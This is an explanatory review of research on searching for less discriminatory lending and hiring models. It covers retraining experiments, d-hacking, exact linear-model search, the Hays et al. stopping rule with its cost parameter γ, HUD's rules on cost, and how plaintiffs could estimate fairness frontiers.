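To test their methods, Laufer and colleagues generated 250 random problems, 164 of which had a less discriminatory model. They compared an exact search with approximate searches using three values of ε. The exact search's worst running times rose steeply when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The approximate searches stayed fast and usually found a less discriminatory model when one existed.

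However, each problem had only four or five types of applicant, so there were at most 32 possible models, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. The simulation is a reasonable test of the code but can't show how well the methods would work for a lender with thousands of applicant types.

All these results assume that the firm knows its applicants' true chances of repaying, but a real firm has to estimate them from a sample. Laufer and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't show that ordinary training on a sample will find a nearly optimal model, though other researchers have developed methods for finding one with several kinds of model.

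### What simple retraining achieved

Laufer and colleagues also tried a search that takes little computation on real data. They used 1994 census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000, and measured the disparity between men and women. For each kind of model, they trained 10,000 versions, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random seeds. They sampled up to 100 of these versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured its disparity again on a separate test set. They repeated the sampling and testing 2,000 times.

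The table compares the chosen model with the average of those it came from. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Search | Change in disparity | Change in usefulness | How often the choice was also best on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −0.0453* | −0.0110 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −0.0170* | −0.0189* | 64% |
| Random forest, resampling | −0.0096* | +0.0119* | 37% |
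| Random forest, new seeds | −0.0058* | +0.0130* | 30% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave the most encouraging results because the disparity fell while the model became more useful. But both reductions in disparity would fall short of a minimum improvement of 0.01. If a lender achieved the larger reduction entirely by approving more women, about 960 more of every 100,000 women who applied would get loans. It is hard to see why a firm should be free to ignore that when the fairer model is no less useful to it.

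A minimum improvement that seems modest alone can also rule out every option when combined with a strict performance standard. The decision tree and logistic regression searches reduced the disparity by more than 0.01, but their average usefulness fell. If the law required a one-point improvement and allowed no loss of performance, none of the four searches would qualify on these averages.

The same searches found no significant reduction in disparity in the German credit data, which had only 1,000 records and a small initial disparity. The chosen model was the best on the test set between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time. Picking one of 100 models at random would succeed 1% of the time, so the first measurement barely helped.

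Even the successful searches often passed over a model that later turned out to have a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising firms merely because they considered and rejected such a model. Firms that search in good faith will regularly reject such models, and a penalty would discourage them from searching.

A smaller gap doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. A lender can narrow a gap by rejecting more men, without approving any more women. In the 2024 version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that a model can reduce the disparity and serve the firm as well as before, yet leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. They suggest also requiring that consumers not be made worse off, which adds little computation. Without such a condition, a two-point reduction that helps nobody would meet a one-point minimum, while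 a half-point reduction that comes entirely from approving more women would not.

### Improvements that disappear on new data

A small improvement may also reflect chance, because the smallest disparity measured among many models, like the best accuracy score, is partly due to luck.

Suppose a firm trains 100 models whose true disparities have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model with the smallest measured disparity will look about 2.8 points better than the average model, but its true advantage will be about 0.6 points. With ten times as much test data, the model selected this way will look about 1.5 points better, and about 1.1 points of that will be real.

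This supports a minimum improvement, as Laufer and colleagues note briefly, but not any particular number, because the right allowance depends on how much data the firm has and how many models it tried. A firm can also measure the chosen model again on fresh data, which removes the effect of picking the luckiest result. If the reduction is still there and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, this reason for ignoring it no longer applies, even to a reduction of half a point. Upstart's monitor took this approach when it required an improvement to be statistically significant but set no minimum size.

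*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) shows how misleading a single measurement can be. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In d-hacking, a firm tries different models or tests until one appears fair, either deliberately or without realising it.

They trained four kinds of model on mortgage records from Boston, using the Fairlearn software to reduce the gap in approval predictions between men and women. They divided the records into training and test data in ten different ways. The second column below shows the division on which logistic regression did best:

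| Model | Average gap over ten tests | Gap on logistic regression's best test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

On German credit data, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points, by far the largest of the four algorithms, but its smallest gap was 0.8 points. A firm that reported only its best test could therefore present logistic regression as the fairest of the four. The apparent improvement is more than 13 points, so a one-point minimum would offer no protection against this.

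Fresh data must also resemble the people the model will be used on. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained models on data from one part of Boston and tested them on data from another. The gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points for logistic regression and also grew for the other three models. The researchers recommend that developers decide on their fairness tests in advance, keep a record of every analysis and check how a model would perform on different populations.

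### Searching every linear model

Researchers have found the best model in practice, even though doing so is difficult in theory. Gillis and colleagues search for the least discriminatory linear model. Such a model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone above a cut-off. Their software represents whether each decision is wrong as a yes-or-no variable and searches for the weights that minimise the disparity.

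The alternative must not reject more applicants who would repay, or approve more who would default, than the baseline does. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model could match the baseline's accuracy while making fewer wrong rejections and more bad loans, and bad loans usually cost a lender more than wrong rejections.

At each stage, the software has the best model found so far and a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model that meets the conditions. When the best model's disparity equals that limit, the software has proved that no such model can have a lower disparity on those data. If the smallest possible disparity is only negligibly below the baseline model's, Gillis and colleagues would let the lender claim that no less discriminatory algorithm exists, but they give no figure for "negligible".

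The 18 audits covered three datasets, two kinds of baseline model and three lending conditions. In 14 of them, the software found the best possible linear model within the one-hour time limit, often in minutes. The audits measured disparity as the gap between groups in how often applicants who would repay were rejected, so the figures aren't directly comparable with gaps in selection rates. In one audit, this gap fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3, and both kinds of lending error became less common.

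In 14 audits, the alternative's disparity rounded to zero at one decimal place. These are the cases in which a ratio tolerance would never excuse the baseline. An absolute minimum of one point would excuse the baseline in six audits, where the alternative reduced the disparity by less than that. In five of those six, the alternative eliminated a disparity that was already no more than one point.

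The software searches on the same data it uses to measure the improvement, so it can find patterns that exist only by chance. In the German credit data, it had about 200 applicants and 56 variables. One alternative rejected none of the applicants who would repay, while the baseline rejected 36% of them. That result is far too good to expect on new applicants. Still, the reduction in disparity held up on separate test data in 15 of the 18 audits.

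Real lending data can therefore be much easier to search than the worst cases in the hardness proof, which weakens the argument that firms need a minimum improvement to make the search possible. But an absolute minimum still gives a firm a sensible place to stop when the software runs out of time. Suppose the best model so far has a disparity of 3.3 points, and the software has proved that no linear model can get below 2.5. Searching further among linear models could reduce the disparity by at most 0.8 points, so a firm with a one-point minimum could stop. Stopping would not protect the firm from a plaintiff who found a larger improvement with a different kind of model or better information about the applicants.

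## When has a developer searched enough?

A developer can use software to prove that no better linear model exists, but with most other kinds of model the developer can only train another one and see whether its disparity is smaller. The next model might always be better, and critics of a duty to search have complained that nobody has proposed a limit. Hays, Laufer, Barocas and Raghavan propose one in their paper on statistical guarantees, which the last section cited on random seeds. They suggest that a developer could stop once the expected gain from one more model no longer justifies the cost of training it.

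### The chance of improving times the size of the improvement

Hays and colleagues describe a developer who repeats the same training procedure with some randomness in each run, such as a new random seed or a new division of the data. Each run produces one model. The developer rules out any model that falls outside the performance tolerance, and so isn't accurate enough to use, then keeps the remaining model with the smallest disparity so far.

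The stopping threshold, γ, is the cost of training one model divided by the value of a unit reduction in disparity. If a model costs $100 to train and a one-point reduction is worth $1,000, γ is a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.001. The developer compares it with:

expected gain = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement when it does

Suppose a lender knows that its models' disparities are spread evenly from 0 to 20 points, and its best model so far has a disparity of 2 points. The next model has a 10% chance of beating it. If it does, the average improvement is one point, so the expected gain is 0.1 points. With γ at 0.1 points, the lender can stop as soon as it finds a model at or below 2 points, which takes ten models on average.

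### A limit for an unknown distribution

A real developer doesn't know how its models' disparities are distributed, so Hays and colleagues replace both factors in the product with upper limits.

If the smallest disparity found so far is *u*, no other model can reduce it by more than *u*, because a disparity can't fall below zero.

The limit on the chance of improving takes more work. Imagine ranking every model the procedure could produce from least to most discriminatory. If the best model so far is in the top 3%, the next one has at most a 3% chance of beating it. The developer can't see this ranking, but a best model found among many random draws is unlikely to rank badly. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, its rank is no worse than

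1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

Here δ is the probability that the limit fails at some point during the search, for example 5%.

The proof treats the search as a series of fair bets. For any share *q*, a gambler bets that the next model won't be among the best *q* of all possible models. A win multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − *q*) and a loss wipes it out, so the gambler breaks even on average. The gambler starts with $1 spread evenly over every value of *q*. If the best model's rank were ever worse than the formula allows, the gambler would have more than $20. A fair game turns $1 into $20 at most 5% of the time, so the formula fails at most 5% of the time.

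The formula allows for a developer who watches the results and decides when to stop, and it limits the chance of improving to 9.9%. If the developer had committed to exactly 70 models, a simpler calculation would limit the chance to 4.2%. The first limit is higher because a developer who keeps checking the results has many more opportunities to be misled by luck.

Algorithm 1 puts the two limits together:

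1. Choose γ and δ.
2. Train a model and measure its disparity.
3. Find the smallest disparity so far.
4. Multiply it by the limit on the chance of improving.
5. If the result is below γ, stop and use the best model. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The search always ends, because the limit on the chance of improving shrinks towards zero. These are the results when the best disparity is 0.10, or 10 points, and δ is 5%:

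| Models trained | Limit on the chance of improving | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 70 | 9.9% | Just under 1 point |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 985 | 1.0% | Just under 0.1 points |

The developer can stop after about 70 models with γ = 0.01, or about 985 with γ = 0.001. The search can end sooner if it finds a model with a smaller disparity.

The limit on size is very cautious, since it treats any better model as if it might have no disparity at all. Hays and colleagues let a developer stop earlier by assuming more about the models it hasn't seen. For the same 10-point disparity, their formulas give:

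| Assumption | Largest average improvement | Models needed if γ = 0.01 | Models needed if γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 70 | 985 |
| Better models are at least as rare as worse ones | 5 points | 30 | 452 |
| No model has a disparity below 8 points | 2 points | 9 | 158 |

The second assumption is plausible for many training procedures. The third is much harder to accept from a defendant, because a firm that assumes no model can reduce the disparity below 8 points has assumed most of what the plaintiff disputes.

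### Retraining on census, employment and mortgage data

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on 1994 census income data, 2018 Alabama employment records and 2017 New York mortgage applications. They measured the disparity between white people and everyone else. They drew 3,000 records from each dataset and trained 5,000 models of each of three kinds: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. They repeated this with 45 samples, and treated the full dataset as the whole population to calculate each model's true disparity.

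Among models from one training method, the largest and smallest disparities were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. Choosing the least discriminatory model therefore reduced accuracy very little in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where the model with the lowest disparity might be about 5% less accurate.

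Most of the benefit came early. After about 60 models, the true expected gain per additional model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point for every combination of data and method. For several combinations, it was tiny after fewer than ten models.

The rule runs without the true expected gain, so it generally stopped tens of models later than a developer with full information would have. It did worse on the mortgage data and with logistic regression. The researchers also tried estimating the likely size of an improvement from the models already trained, but this made the limits slightly looser because the estimate used up part of the 5% failure probability.

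The experiments trained about 4 million models in 137 days of processor time, which would cost about $165 to rent, or $0.00004 per model. A lender might train its model on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which would make each run more expensive. More data would probably also make the models more alike, so neither the cost nor the figure of 60 models should be taken as typical of industry.

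#### When measured disparities are noisy

The 5% failure probability is reliable when the developer can measure each disparity exactly. When the researchers tested the limit with exact measurements, they simulated 225,000 searches for each dataset and method, and the limit failed fewer than ten times. When disparities were measured on small test sets, the limit failed in 0% to 48% of searches. The highest failure rates came from random forests trained with Fairlearn on the employment data. On the mortgage data, the failure rate never exceeded 5%.

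When measurements are noisy, the guarantee also requires that real improvements be, on average, no larger than measured ones. This condition is often reasonable, because when a model looks like the best so far, part of its measured lead is usually luck. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to violations of their condition, and they consider those violations a side effect of simulating searches from a fixed pool of models.

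The inequality in the paper's formula is reversed. It requires real improvements to be at least as large as measured ones, so the guarantee doesn't follow. The appendix checks the formula as printed, so its finding that the condition usually holds doesn't support the guarantee. The error looks easy to correct in theory, but for now a firm with a small test set can't safely tell a court that its certificate has only a 5% chance of being wrong.

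### The price that γ puts on fairness

A γ of 0.01 means that a one-point reduction in the gap is worth no more than the cost of training one model, though it can be mistaken for a one-point tolerance. At the experiments' prices, that cost is $0.00004. If a lender has 100,000 women applicants and narrows the gap by approving more of them, a one-point reduction means 1,000 more loans. Even γ = 0.001 would value all 1,000 loans at a total of $0.0004. If each model cost $10,000 to train, the same γ would value them at $100 each, which is at least arguable.

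A developer should therefore calculate γ from actual costs instead of reusing a number that seemed negligible elsewhere, such as the 0.01 that Laufer and colleagues suggested ignoring when comparing two models. A gain that is negligible for one model can add up over many. The lender whose lowest disparity so far is 2 points expects its next model to reduce that by only 0.1 points, but 100 more models would bring its expected disparity down to about 0.2 points.

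Hays and colleagues argue that each extra model costs as much as the last and can't be expected to add more, so if one isn't worth its cost, 100 aren't either. This argument holds if γ is the ratio of cost to value, but not if someone chose γ because the gain looked small, since 100 more models at $0.00004 each would cost less than a cent.

The rule can also require too much searching. With γ = 0.01, eliminating a 10-point disparity altogether is worth the cost of ten models, yet without further assumptions the developer must train about 70. With γ = 0.001, it is worth the cost of 100 models, and the developer must train about 985. The developer trains the extra models to prove that the search has gone far enough, not necessarily because more searching is worthwhile. That may be justified when models cost almost nothing to train and the proof could help in a lawsuit, but it would be hard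 to justify when each model costs $10,000.

Strict accuracy requirements also raise γ. If only one model in ten is accurate enough to use, each usable model costs ten times as much as it would if every model were, so γ is ten times as high and the search ends sooner. A firm could therefore shorten its search just by tightening its performance tolerance.

The value placed on reducing the disparity is the most contestable part of the calculation. The firm pays for training, but rejected applicants bear the disparity, so a self-interested firm might count only the legal risk it avoids. Hays and colleagues leave others to set this value, but they point out that a firm's decision to stop searching can reveal the value it used.

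Suppose a firm follows the rule without extra assumptions and stops after 200 models, with a best disparity of 10 points. Its γ must have been about 0.4 points. If each model cost $100, the firm valued a one-point reduction at about $245, which for the lender with 100,000 women applicants is about 25 cents per loan. A regulator could ask the firm to justify that figure. This works less well if the firm stopped for another reason, such as a deadline, because the true expected gain may have been far below the limit.

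### What housing regulators have said about costs

Regulators have not set a value for this calculation, and their wording on costs has changed with each administration. Under a 2020 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, a plaintiff had to prove that an alternative served the defendant's interest equally well without "materially greater costs" or "other material burdens", according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC). HUD (2020) also declined to define a "significant" disparity or require a minimum number of victims, because the answer would vary from case to case.

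Civil rights groups sued, and the ACLU's *OCA v. Carson Complaint* (2020) argued that every court to consider the question had rejected such a cost test. According to HUD (2021), a federal court intervened before the rule's effective date. The rule never took effect, and the department's 2013 standard stayed in force, as CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, told its members.

HUD (2023) was less strict about cost when it formally reinstated the 2013 standard. It said an alternative would not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost" (quoted by Hays and colleagues). In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact rule and leave the standard to the courts. The removal was still a proposal that August, when HUD (2026) reopened the comment period.

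Neither version requires a defendant to adopt an alternative whatever the expense, and the 2023 wording doesn't let it reject one over a trivial expense. Neither specifies an amount. Both concern the cost of using an alternative, whereas γ measures the cost of searching for one. For models as cheap to retrain as those in the experiments, the difference in wording would hardly affect retraining. Legal review and validation cost much more, but a developer can limit them to the few best candidates.

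### Searching beyond one training procedure

A certificate from the stopping rule covers only the training procedure the developer fixed at the start. Suppose that procedure has no randomness, so it returns the same model every time. If that model has a 10-point disparity, the developer can stop after 70 identical runs with γ = 0.01. The certificate would be correct, since running the procedure again won't help, but it wouldn't show what other variables, more data or a different kind of model could achieve.

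Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a larger search. If the rule shows that retraining is no longer worthwhile after 100 models, the developer can work on the data or the variables instead. A firm that trained a million models when 100 would have done nearly as well might even have to explain why it kept retraining. The developer can also broaden the procedure itself, for instance by choosing at random among several algorithms and settings.

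*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting the search with the choice of algorithm. It calls this a horizontal search, while a vertical search adjusts one kind of model. The horizontal search is meant as a cheap first step for firms that can't afford a long search. Most of the paper's authors work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation.

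They trained five kinds of model to predict approvals and denials in national mortgage data from 2021. One gap in error rates between white and Black applicants ranged from 4 percentage points for a nearest-neighbours model, which classifies applicants by the most similar past cases, to 43 for a random forest. The random forest was also the most accurate, with a median accuracy above 67%.

The choice of algorithm mattered, but the experiment doesn't show that a lender could switch without losing accuracy. The data contained past lending decisions but no record of repayment, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan would have been repaid and every denied one would have defaulted. A model that reproduced past discrimination would therefore count as accurate. The lowest denial rate for Black applicants also came from a model that used race as an input, which a lender generally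 can't lawfully do.

A firm could combine the two ideas by applying the stopping rule to each kind of model separately. With five kinds, it would set each failure probability at 1% to keep the total at 5%. For a best disparity of 10 points and γ = 0.01, this raises the requirement from about 70 models to 87 of each kind, or 435 in all. The much broader search justifies the extra training, at least when each model takes little compute to train.

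### How an outsider could show that a better model exists

A plaintiff usually can't retrain the firm's model, because the firm treats its data and methods as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the plaintiff could instead show that a better model must exist, without building it.

They use a curve that gives the smallest prediction error a model can achieve at each level of disparity. Suppose the firm's model has a disparity of 8 points, and the curve shows that a model of the same size could predict equally well with a disparity of 5. Then there should be a less discriminatory alternative that reduces the disparity by at least 3 points. A large distance from the curve suggests that the firm could have found such an alternative without much effort.

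Tracing the curve directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that lets the plaintiff train small ones and extrapolate:

smallest error = constant + *C*/*N*^α + *C*/*D*^β + a term that depends on the disparity

*N* is the size of the model and *D* is the number of training records. As either grows, the whole curve moves down but keeps its shape. The plaintiff would proceed as follows:

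1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the firm's model and its training set.
2. Train small models with different penalties for disparity.
3. Plot each model's error and disparity, and trace the best results.
4. Fit the formula's seven constants to that curve.
5. Put in the size of the firm's model and training set to predict the curve for a model like the firm's.

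Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. That would take very little compute, but fitting seven constants to seven models leaves almost no data to check the fit. In their own experiments, they trained three models at each of 100 penalty settings. The predicted curves matched the results fairly well as the models grew, although several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

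These results come from artificial data with 10,000 records and 20 variables, and the researchers varied only the size of the model, not the amount of data. The method gives no margin of error, which a court would want before accepting that a 3-point improvement is possible. It also measures disparity by the groups' average scores, which can hide a gap in selection rates. A plaintiff would have to repeat the test on real lending or hiring data, using the same measure of disparity as the rest of the case.

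A firm's certificate and a plaintiff's curve could both be accurate for the same model. The certificate might show that more runs of the firm's usual procedure would gain less than a tenth of a point, while the curve shows that training with a penalty for disparity would gain three points. A judge who saw both would have good reason to ask why the firm never tried the penalty. Cen and colleagues accept that a court might refuse to treat a curve as proof of an alternative, but they think it could still persuade a judge to give the plaintiff access to the firm's model and data.
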